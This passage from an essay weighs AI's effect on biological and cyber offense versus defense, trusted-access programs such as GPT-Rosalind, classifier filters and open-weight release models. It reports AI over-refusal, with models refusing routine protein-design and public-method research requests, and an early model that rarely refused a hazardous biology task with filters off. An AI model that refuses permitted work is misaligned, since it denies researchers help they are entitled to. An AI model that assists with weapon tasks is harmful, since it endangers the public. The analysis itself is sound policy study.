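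Attackers can also get caught. Suppose each attempt has a 3.125% chance of success, and each failure carries a 20% chance of arrest. An attacker who never gives up then has only about a 14% chance of succeeding before being arrested. Without the risk of arrest, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. But one attacker's arrest does not stop the others, so detection limits how many times each attacker can try much more than it limits how many attackers there are.

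Biological attacks are rare. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera that the main reasons are that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. A virus is hard to aim, attackers can't control when it spreads, and vaccinating their own side first would reveal the plan. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

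This reasoning applies well to attackers who want something specific, such as territory or the release of prisoners. It applies less well to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, regardless of who they are. Olvera accepts that new kinds of attackers could appear, for example among people whose lives a large economic shock has upended.

Experts also disagree about how many people have the ability. Olvera reports two experts' estimates for the United States. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. The other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one step is and whether colleagues would notice the work. Their figures can differ by a factor of more than 100. The estimates cover only how many people could do this today, not how many would want to or what AI adds.

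Righetti's model combines ability, motive and success for attackers working alone or in groups of up to five. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make a known virus and avoid being stopped. At most about one in three million of them would try in a given year, and about 20% of releases would grow into an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths. The model gives a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. Dividing that by the 20% implies a capable attempt about once every 130 years.

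Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make such a virus and also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1%. The chance rises less than the number of people because Righetti assumes that these graduates are less likely to try than trained biologists. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one epidemic rises from about 7% to about 41%.

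These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and the model leaves out states and larger groups. But it shows that a large increase in the number of people capable of attacking would be dangerous even if skeptics are right that nearly everyone who could attack never will.

### When both sides invest more

AI will probably increase what both sides can do, though the discussion so far has treated the defender's capabilities as fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-flaw example, increases on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later.

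If there are *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) of its flaws to be usable because the defender has missed them. When both sides find only a few, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Few usable flaws remain once both sides find most of them.

Their model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. The attacker can concentrate on a few points of the front, while the defender has to spread out because it does not know where the attack will come. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in France, so German forces had to cover many possible sites. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have comfortably defended every site it thought plausible, because only so many troops can usefully fight on one beach.

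They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a route can reduce the attacker's success there to about zero.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a poorly covered route.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and does significant damage if it succeeds on even one.

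Garfinkel and Dafoe did not check these conditions for biology, but on a rough check the last two seem to hold. Present defenses surely have gaps, and one contagious outbreak can be enough for a catastrophe. The first holds partly, since a good vaccine greatly reduces the harm from one pathogen but rarely eliminates it, and people have to receive it in time.

The second condition is the doubtful one. Defenders can't cover every route with vaccines, because there are too many possible pathogens. Pathogen-agnostic measures make the condition much more plausible, even if they are imperfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cutting transmission by 70% brings that to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. So whether more investment eventually favors defense in biology seems to depend largely on the kind of defense it funds.

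Missile defense shows what happens without saturation. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. One missile in ten gets through, so ten missiles produce one hit and a hundred produce ten. Each time both sides double their spending, the damage doubles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably works this way, because interceptors start to get in each other's way before there are enough of them to stop every missile. Defenders can still do better by outspending the attacker, since two interceptors per missile would let only one in a hundred through. A biological defense that responded to each pathogen separately might have the same problem.

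Biology may also not have reached the peak yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If so, the long-run result offers little reassurance, because equal investment by both sides would increase the attackers' advantage before reducing it.

Defenders also have to make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that are slow to improve their computer security, points out that attackers gain if they invest and defenders don't. In the ten-flaw example, suppose each side starts by finding two flaws, which leaves the attacker with 1.6 usable ones. If the attacker improves enough to find all ten and the defender still finds two, the attacker has eight.

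When defenders use AI, the results can be fairly even. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computer systems in live contests. When a defense counted only if it also kept the service running, the success rates of attack and defense did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against the idea that AI must favor attackers in every field, though it does not prove the two sides were equal, and fixing a program takes much less time than stopping an outbreak.

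### Has technology shifted the balance before?

Some skeptics give more weight to the historical record than to the details of any model. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that enormous technical changes have had little visible effect on the balance between offense and defense. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per person varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. Tabarrok concludes that people who expect AI to be different need a lot of evidence.

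Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are usually defenders too. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that favors offense may not change who wins. A follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders respond to prices and can afford to spend more on stopping a new weapon when it threatens more. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective defense that cost less than its carriers were worth.

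The first explanation does not apply well to the attacker in this debate, who wants to cause a pandemic, does not care about surviving it, and so has nothing to defend. The second applies better, since a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars and almost any useful defense would be cheap by comparison. But being willing to pay for a defense is not enough if it takes years to build and the attack comes before it is ready.

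Deaths in war are also a poor measure of the balance, because they depend on how often leaders choose to fight and how many deaths a country will accept before it gives up. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns strongly favored the defender, and millions died anyway. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a draft paper from 1997, argues that the historical record reverses the usual view of how military technology affects war. One possible reason is that a strong offense makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, so cautious leaders avoid starting one. If a strong offense can make wars rarer, steady death rates do not show that the balance stayed the same.

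A flat average can also hide great loss of life. The death rate in Tabarrok's data varies between roughly one and 100 per 100,000 people a year, or between 80,000 and eight million deaths a year at today's population. According to a comment on *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population but hardly shows up in global figures.

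To adjust, defenders also have to learn from failures that people survive. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* observes that people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but argues that this does not really work when a failure could be catastrophic. Cybersecurity defenders have had decades of small attacks to learn from, while biological defenders have had very few deliberate attacks, although natural outbreaks provide some practice.

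Finally, rare catastrophes leave little evidence either way. If nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic in 50 years, that is good evidence against a yearly risk much above 6%, because a higher risk would probably have produced at least one by now. It is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. At Righetti's estimate without advanced AI, 50 years would pass without such an epidemic about 93% of the time. At the estimate for the AI scenario, which is seven times as high, that would still happen about 59% of the time.

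## The case for giving defenders access first

People who want to restrict dangerous capabilities and people who think attackers face the harder task disagree about how much danger there is, but both could support giving the most useful capabilities to defenders and withholding them from other users. Open access helps both attackers and defenders, and a ban hinders both, but a developer that can tell them apart can give access to defenders alone.

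In Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-flaw example, a new AI model that lets both sides find five flaws instead of two leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker's expected number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 2.5. If only the defender gets the model, that number falls to 1.0, and the defender is better off at least until attackers get an equally good model.

Unequal access also reduces the main harm of restrictions, which is the loss to legitimate research. To take invented numbers, suppose a restriction saves 500 lives a year by preventing attacks but leads to 600 deaths by slowing medical research. If the developer gives access to the researchers who do 80% of the affected work, the loss falls to 120 lives. Even if a few attackers get through the vetting, and the restriction now saves only 450 lives, it is clearly worth having. The size of this benefit depends heavily on whether developers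 can admit the researchers who do most of the affected work while keeping out most attackers.

### Differential access

A detailed June 2025 proposal for cybersecurity defines *differential access* as shaping who can use advanced AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It argues that developers currently consider how people could misuse a capability, but rarely ask which defenders need it and could use it safely. Meanwhile, attackers may be using open models that are only slightly behind, or stolen copies of better ones. If so, withholding a capability from everyone can leave defenders more exposed than before.

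The proposal describes three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, or ones that open models already match | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Checked users, in tiers with different safeguards |
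| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give minor hackers the abilities of a state | A few closely monitored defenders |

To choose among them, a developer first tests the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should use the higher score. The developer then decides what it wants defenders to achieve, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software. It looks for people who can do that and judges them on whether they can use the model well, whether they can keep it secure, and how many other people depend on them.

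Different users of the same model can be placed in different access tiers. In the proposal's example of managed access, the makers of major operating systems get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers get a version that can demonstrate a flaw but will not plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a version with the ordinary safeguards. Even under "deny by default", the proposal recommends helping defenders in some way. For example, a government could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organizations' security.

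One objection is that the defenders who qualify most easily often need the least help. A large software company has security staff and good controls, while a school or a small hospital may have neither and still be a target. The proposal acknowledges that restricted access could widen this gap, so it favors defenders whose work protects others. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even without access to the model. This works well for flaws in shared software but does much less for a hospital whose own network is badly configured.

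### What carries over to biology

The case for giving a few chosen defenders early access is in some ways stronger in biology. A few specialist teams design vaccines, and hardly any hospital would design its own, whatever AI models it had. A vaccine, a diagnostic test or a better way of screening DNA orders can also protect people who never use AI.

But someone still has to pay for what those teams develop and get it to people. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the US administration's 2027 budget request would eliminate the federal Hospital Preparedness Program but spare the national stockpile and work on drugs and vaccines. Giving scientists better models would not make up for less prepared hospitals.

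Drugs take much longer to develop than software fixes, so biological defenders probably need either a much longer head start than software defenders do or a lasting difference in access.

Cybersecurity and biology also differ in who wants advanced capabilities. In cybersecurity, it is mostly attackers and people who work in security, whereas in biology most are neither attackers nor defenders but researchers studying cancer, crops or inherited diseases. A program that admitted only biodefense laboratories might strengthen biodefense, but it would miss most of the benefit to medicine.

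The idea of tiers carries over well. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort biological questions into three sets:

- A very narrow set of topics could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for general users, and developers should leave the material out of training data.
- Some research has notable potential for misuse but also real scientific value. Models should discuss it with verified researchers.
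- Models should answer all other questions for everyone, including harmless questions about risky subjects.

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 test questions so that developers can check whether their models draw the lines in these places. Marshall and colleagues think the dangerous material is a tiny fraction of biology. If they are right, most biologists would rarely need special permission, and trusted access would matter mainly to people working on the middle set.

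### How GPT-Rosalind works

The most developed example is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for biology and drug research. OpenAI announced it on April 16 (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and at first offered it only to approved business customers in the United States. In May the company started Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for people building defenses. In September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide.

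The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is GPT-5.5 with further training on the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available models, so the main safeguard is the decision about who gets access.

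Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good governance and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI reviews the proposed use, and for applicants outside government it also verifies the business and screens it for compliance problems. During the research preview, OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, required a government ID check and a designated person accountable for safety.

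OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two levels of access now available. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. The Research tier is for frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Moving up to it requires another review. Customers at either level can use the models only for internal work, so they cannot build a product that gives outsiders the capability. Approval for one university laboratory does not cover the university's other laboratories.

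Scientists do not all have an equal chance of getting access, even when it is described as "worldwide". In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only those at US universities can apply. A university laboratory in Nigeria that wants to design a vaccine for a local disease could either seek a business agreement or apply to Rosalind Biodefense, which accepts applicants from any country and gives them free use of the model.

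### Which defenders take part, and what they have achieved

OpenAI is helping defenders now because it expects similar capabilities to keep spreading. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it wants trusted partners to build the strongest defenses before less responsible people can use such capabilities for harm. Its approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful.

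OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early participants whose work covers different parts of defense. Fourth Eon Biosecurity builds systems that screen DNA orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining AI with simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate drugs and vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen engineered enzymes faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to shorten the development of new vaccines to 100 days. Selected US and allied government agencies can apply separately, for work such as early warning and outbreak planning.

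The published results are mostly test scores. OpenAI reported in April that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in a public benchmark of research skills. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, also tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th percentile at designing new ones. Using the best of ten attempts overstates how well the model compares with the experts unless they also had ten tries.

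GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory problems, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, a useful but not huge improvement. On tests of virology and biological threats, it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to produce its answers. Vetted users may therefore benefit more from having fewer requests refused than from any knowledge the ordinary model lacks.

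None of these scores shows that a defender has developed a vaccine faster or noticed an outbreak sooner. OpenAI writes that people should judge its biodefense work by such outcomes, but most of what it has published about its partners describes their plans.

### Vetting makes mistakes in both directions

Any vetting process will admit some malicious applicants and reject some honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are malicious. If the reviewers catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the others, they admit one attacker and turn away about 500 honest researchers, so fewer than 2% of the people they reject are malicious.

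If stricter reviewers catch 99% of attackers but wrongly reject 30% of honest researchers, the expected number of attackers who get access falls to 0.1, but about 3,000 honest researchers are shut out. The stricter process shuts out nearly 2,800 more honest researchers for each additional attacker it stops. That could be worth it if one attacker might start a pandemic, but not if the rejected attackers could use another company's model.

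The hardest person for these checks to catch is a qualified scientist at a respectable institution. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, would probably have passed most of them. A model may help someone like Ivins less than it would help an amateur, because he already has the training and the laboratory, but a small increase in an expert's abilities might still be worse than a large increase in an amateur's.

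Vetting can continue after a customer gets access. OpenAI monitors approved customers for signs of weapons work or of use that does not match their stated purpose, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. But without real-time blocking, a reviewer may discover a dangerous answer only after the user has read it.

A model's own refusals matter most for trusted users, who may have access without the filters. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes an early version of OpenAI's flagship model that refused a hazardous task only about 2% of the time when its biological filters were switched off. Earlier models had refused every time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that always refused. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have received this help, but a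 trusted user without the filters might have. Outside testing found the problem before release, which is a good reason to test the versions that trusted users get as well as the public ones.

### Controls on everyone else

Trusted access gives defenders an advantage only if other people can't get the same help. Developers of hosted models mostly limit that help by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts.

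The filters are usually classifiers, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how they work on Claude Fable 5. When a classifier detects a biology task that Anthropic wants to restrict, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is less frustrating than a refusal, but a researcher still doesn't get the better model's answer.

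Account monitoring can help catch misuse that is spread across many requests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that somebody can divide a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A filter that judges one answer at a time could let them all through. Someone who reviews the whole account is more likely to notice the pattern, though companies with confidential research may not like having their accounts reviewed.

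Amodei puts the cost of these filters at close to 5% of the cost of serving some models, but that figure leaves out the burden on users, which may be much larger. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because improving the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Since the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, most of what the old one caught was apparently harmless. The improvement mainly helps patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not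 yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### How often researchers are refused

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests (*RefusalBench*, 2026). The requests came in groups of three that described the same task but involved different proteins, from a harmless human protein to one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. One model refused 0.1% of the requests and another refused 94.6%.

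A model's developer predicted refusals well, but its country of origin did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as for other models. If other models refused 10% of requests, Anthropic's refusal rate would be about 70%. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals had the same safety-policy reason, which suggests a standard response more than a judgment about each case.

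A model can refuse often and still be bad at recognizing danger. Weidener and colleagues scored models using Youden's J, which here is roughly the refusal rate on sensitive requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 80% of sensitive requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75, while a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than earlier versions' scores, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Its extra refusals seem to have burdened researchers without improving safety.

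These results cover only protein design and predate Anthropic's August changes. It is also unclear whether a model should refuse the sensitive requests, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. But the difference between 0.1% and 94.6% is far too large for these caveats to explain.

Even a low refusal rate can disrupt a long project. Scientists increasingly use models as agents that carry out many steps in a row, and a refusal at any step can stop the work. A model that refuses 5% of steps would interrupt about 64% of 20-step projects. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests agents for this problem on routine tasks from the published literature, so an agent that refuses one is withholding help with a method that is already public.

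Some users also cannot tell what they are allowed to ask. A subscriber of about three years, who uses the models for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning, describes this problem in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The subscriber reports getting a warning that pointed to trusted access, then asking for whatever part of the answer was permitted and getting the same warning again. One complaint is little evidence of how common this is, but the work it describes is ordinary academic work.

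Supporters of restriction could reasonably reply that some inconvenience is worth it to stop a pandemic, if the refusals stop attackers. But three of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested did not reliably refuse even the requests chosen as clear cases for refusal. An attacker can look for the most permissive model that is good enough, while a researcher whose employer has approved only one model may have to put up with its refusals. Stricter rules at one company may therefore burden its honest users more than they hinder attackers, unless its model is much better than the permissive ones or other companies adopt similar rules.

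### Companies as gatekeepers

Trusted access could fix many of these wrongful refusals. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI has a separate tier for organizations that want to use its mainstream models for biology and do not need GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI keeps considerable control over that tier. Under the terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers have to name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end their access in its "sole discretion" and without a refund. A laboratory that has organized years of work around a model could lose access to it because of a false alarm or a change in company policy.

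Rejected applicants may also not learn why they failed. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on unsuccessful ones, though applicants can revise and resubmit. The program favors projects with a clear plan for sharing their results, which should help people who did not get access, but a private company still decides which defenses look most promising.

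Governments have so far left much of this to the companies. Buntz reports that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a federal process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. About a week later, OpenAI began offering its biology model to government agencies on terms it had set itself.

The main reply is that the alternative may be worse for researchers. A company that worries about misuse but can't check its users will probably block everyone, which is roughly what happened to biologists when Fable 5 launched. An imperfect access program at least lets some researchers work. Scientists also already accept gatekeepers for dangerous materials, such as the US federal program that controls who can possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

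The federal program operates under public law, while an AI company's decisions about access are mostly a matter of contract. Companies could narrow that difference without weakening their safeguards. They could publish how many applicants they accept and how long decisions take, give rejected applicants a reason when it is safe, and let them appeal to someone outside the company.

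## The case for wide release

Publishing a model's weights gives the same model to everyone, including would-be attackers and scientists whom a trusted-access program would have turned away. Supporters of open weights must therefore explain why defenders would gain more than attackers, and their best answer is that the most dangerous attackers will get a similar model anyway. If that is true, withholding a model mainly delays defenders.

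### Who can find a substitute

A state agency or a rich criminal group has several ways to get a capability that a company is withholding. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mentions stealing the weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through a middleman and using a comparable foreign model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software can realistically use only the last, and only after somebody has released such a model.

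Open weights also give defenders things a hosted model can't. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users of an open-weight model can run it privately, adapt it to a task and count on it not to change. A hospital, for example, could analyze patient records without sending them to an AI company. Some safety research also requires the weights. Commey adds that many independent defenders can cover software, languages and countries that one central team would not reach.

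In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Commey, the company wanted AI help to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial hosted models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. A laboratory studying samples from a suspicious outbreak could easily run into similar refusals.

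But Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, and a developer could supply one to vetted emergency responders without publishing it. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model ready in advance. That would solve the problem for organizations that plan ahead and pass the vetting, but not for the scattered defenders whom supporters of open weights worry about most.

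### When publication helps attackers more

The argument that attackers will get the capability anyway is older than today's models. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the largest version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics responded with an argument from computer security, where researchers often publish the flaws they find. They said that attackers can probably find a flaw themselves and that defenders need to know about it.

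*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that reply works outside computer security. It works for software because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Research that explains how to make such a virus may give defenders little they can use. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

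Shevlane and Dafoe also considered which attackers gain the most from publication. They place these attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Publication makes little difference to anyone else. Who gains also depends on what is published, since a scientific insight is most useful to experts, while the weights are most useful to people who could not afford to train the model. A modern AI model probably extends the zone to less skilled people, because it can explain things that a reader of a scientific paper would have to work out alone.

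Critics of wide release have two replies to the claim that attackers would get the knowledge anyway. First, a state may be able to reproduce the research, but most potential attackers are not states, so it is a mistake to judge them all by the most capable. Second, researchers should ignore the likelihood that somebody else will publish and ask what they would want their whole field to do. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference, even though together they gave the capability to everyone.

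The second reply seems right for laboratories that can influence one another. It is less convincing for a company that has good reason to think a foreign rival will publish a similar model anyway. In that case, restraint still hurts defenders, and its benefit lasts only until the rival releases its model.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will have a negative effect on security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not count benefits outside security, such as faster science and economic growth, so research could harm security and still be worth publishing. Their main AI examples are fake text and imitated voices, and they argue from how those misuses work instead of measuring harm. I think their conclusion is a good reason not to assume that openness helps defenders, but I would not use it to estimate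 how often openness hurts them.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey's model turns much of this disagreement into a calculation. In it, a developer already has a dual-use AI model and must decide how to release it. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute if the developer restricts access. Most opportunistic attackers cannot, and there are more of them when access is easy. Defenders are a large, scattered group of organizations and individuals.

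The developer can choose among four policies:

- Under *controlled access*, it hosts the model or limits who can use it.
- Under a *defender-first window*, it gives selected defenders the model and later publishes the weights.
- It can publish *safeguarded open weights* immediately, with default protections such as refusals.
- It can publish *minimally restricted open weights* immediately, with almost no such protections.

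Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the default protections from open weights. Those protections still discourage many opportunistic users, but they hinder some legitimate work.

While access is restricted, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random length of time. Each group finds one at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. The rates of independent routes to a substitute add up, so a group with a rate of 0.2 through theft and 0.5 through foreign releases has a total rate of 0.7.

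Commey compares how much restriction hurts each group by adding up the time the group has the capability, counting later years for less. With a yearly discount rate of ρ, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). At the baseline ρ of 0.35, sophisticated attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access under restriction and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 under immediate release, so attackers lose 0.77 years to restriction and defenders lose 0.95.

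The total always rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Commey calls the analytic results elementary. The result is still useful because people who defend a restriction often say that it delays misuse without asking who else it delays. However, it doesn't show that the developer should release the model. In the baseline, restriction still delays sophisticated attackers by about a year on average, and opportunistic attackers for much longer.

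### What release adds for each group

Some people who would receive a released model would have found a substitute anyway. If the model is worth *q* units of useful capability to a group, then after *t* years release adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) on average, which is *q* multiplied by the chance that the group would still have had no substitute.

In one of Commey's examples, λ is 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, and the model is worth one unit to each. After a year, release has added 0.819 units for attackers and 0.223 for defenders. Attackers gain about 3.7 times as much because, without release, they would probably still have had no substitute, while most defenders would already have found one. This is the opposite of what supporters of open weights expect, and it could happen if, for example, trusted-access programs work well and attackers find it hard to steal weights.

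Release can help attackers more than defenders, even when attackers find substitutes faster, if the model is worth more to them. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at a rate of 0.5, but the model is worth five units to attackers and one to defenders. Release then adds 0.677 units for attackers and 0.607 for defenders.

Opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero if they cannot find a substitute, so they gain almost the full value of the model. Whether release is worthwhile can therefore depend on how much harm they do with it, as well as on the harm done by states and professional criminals. At the baseline rates, releasing a model worth one unit to everyone has, after a year, added about 0.50 units for defenders, 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and nearly one for opportunistic attackers. As an invented example, each unit might prevent ten deaths when defenders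 have it, cause eight when sophisticated attackers have it and cause one when opportunistic attackers have it. Release then prevents about 5.0 deaths and causes 4.1. But if opportunistic attackers cause three deaths per unit, release causes 6.1 deaths and is no longer worthwhile.

The case for release is simplest when a hostile state already has an equally good model, because restriction then takes nothing from that state but may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey shows that even then a developer should restrict the model if doing so prevents enough misuse and irreversible loss.

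### Whether defenders can use a head start

A defender-first window works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody wins the race before the window closes.

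In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5), while attackers take three months to find a substitute (λ = 4). A one-year window then works only about 11% of the time. A longer window would hardly help, because even with unlimited time defenders would deploy first only one time in nine. Helping defenders deploy eight times as fast would raise the one-year window's chance of working to about 50%. In the baseline, where defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, that chance is roughly 70%.

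The announced length of a head start is a poor measure of its value. Commey would tie public release to milestones, such as the number of systems defenders have protected. This is sensible, although a developer that waits for every defender to finish might never release.

### Which policy comes out ahead

Commey scores each of the four policies by adding its benefits and subtracting misuse, delay and irreversible losses. Commey then varies 13 of the inputs to make 2,048 settings and records which policy scores best in each. The table also shows what happens when the inputs vary over wider ranges.

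| Policy | Baseline score | Share of settings won | Share won with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Nobody has measured the inputs, and Commey chose their ranges to illustrate the arguments, so these shares are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of the settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The finding that open weights won most often therefore reflects the choice of ranges more than it reflects the world.

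Controlled access wins in 25.3% of settings in the quarter where sophisticated attackers are slowest relative to defenders at finding substitutes, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. That fits the argument for wide release, but opportunistic misuse matters more. Controlled access wins in only 2.5% of settings in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The wider benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, also matter more than the attackers' relative speed.

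The defender-first window's win in the baseline case is also fragile. The window's best length is 1.72 years, and the model discounts the future so heavily that delaying an irreversible loss by that long cuts its weight in the score by about 45%. That improves the window's score by about 0.17 units, but the window beats immediate release with safeguards by less than 0.05, so immediate release would win if that loss were not discounted. The result is therefore unreliable for anyone who cares about a pandemic in two years nearly as much as one today. Immediate release is not necessarily best for them either, because they might also think the irreversible loss is much larger than Commey assumes.

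### What changes in biology

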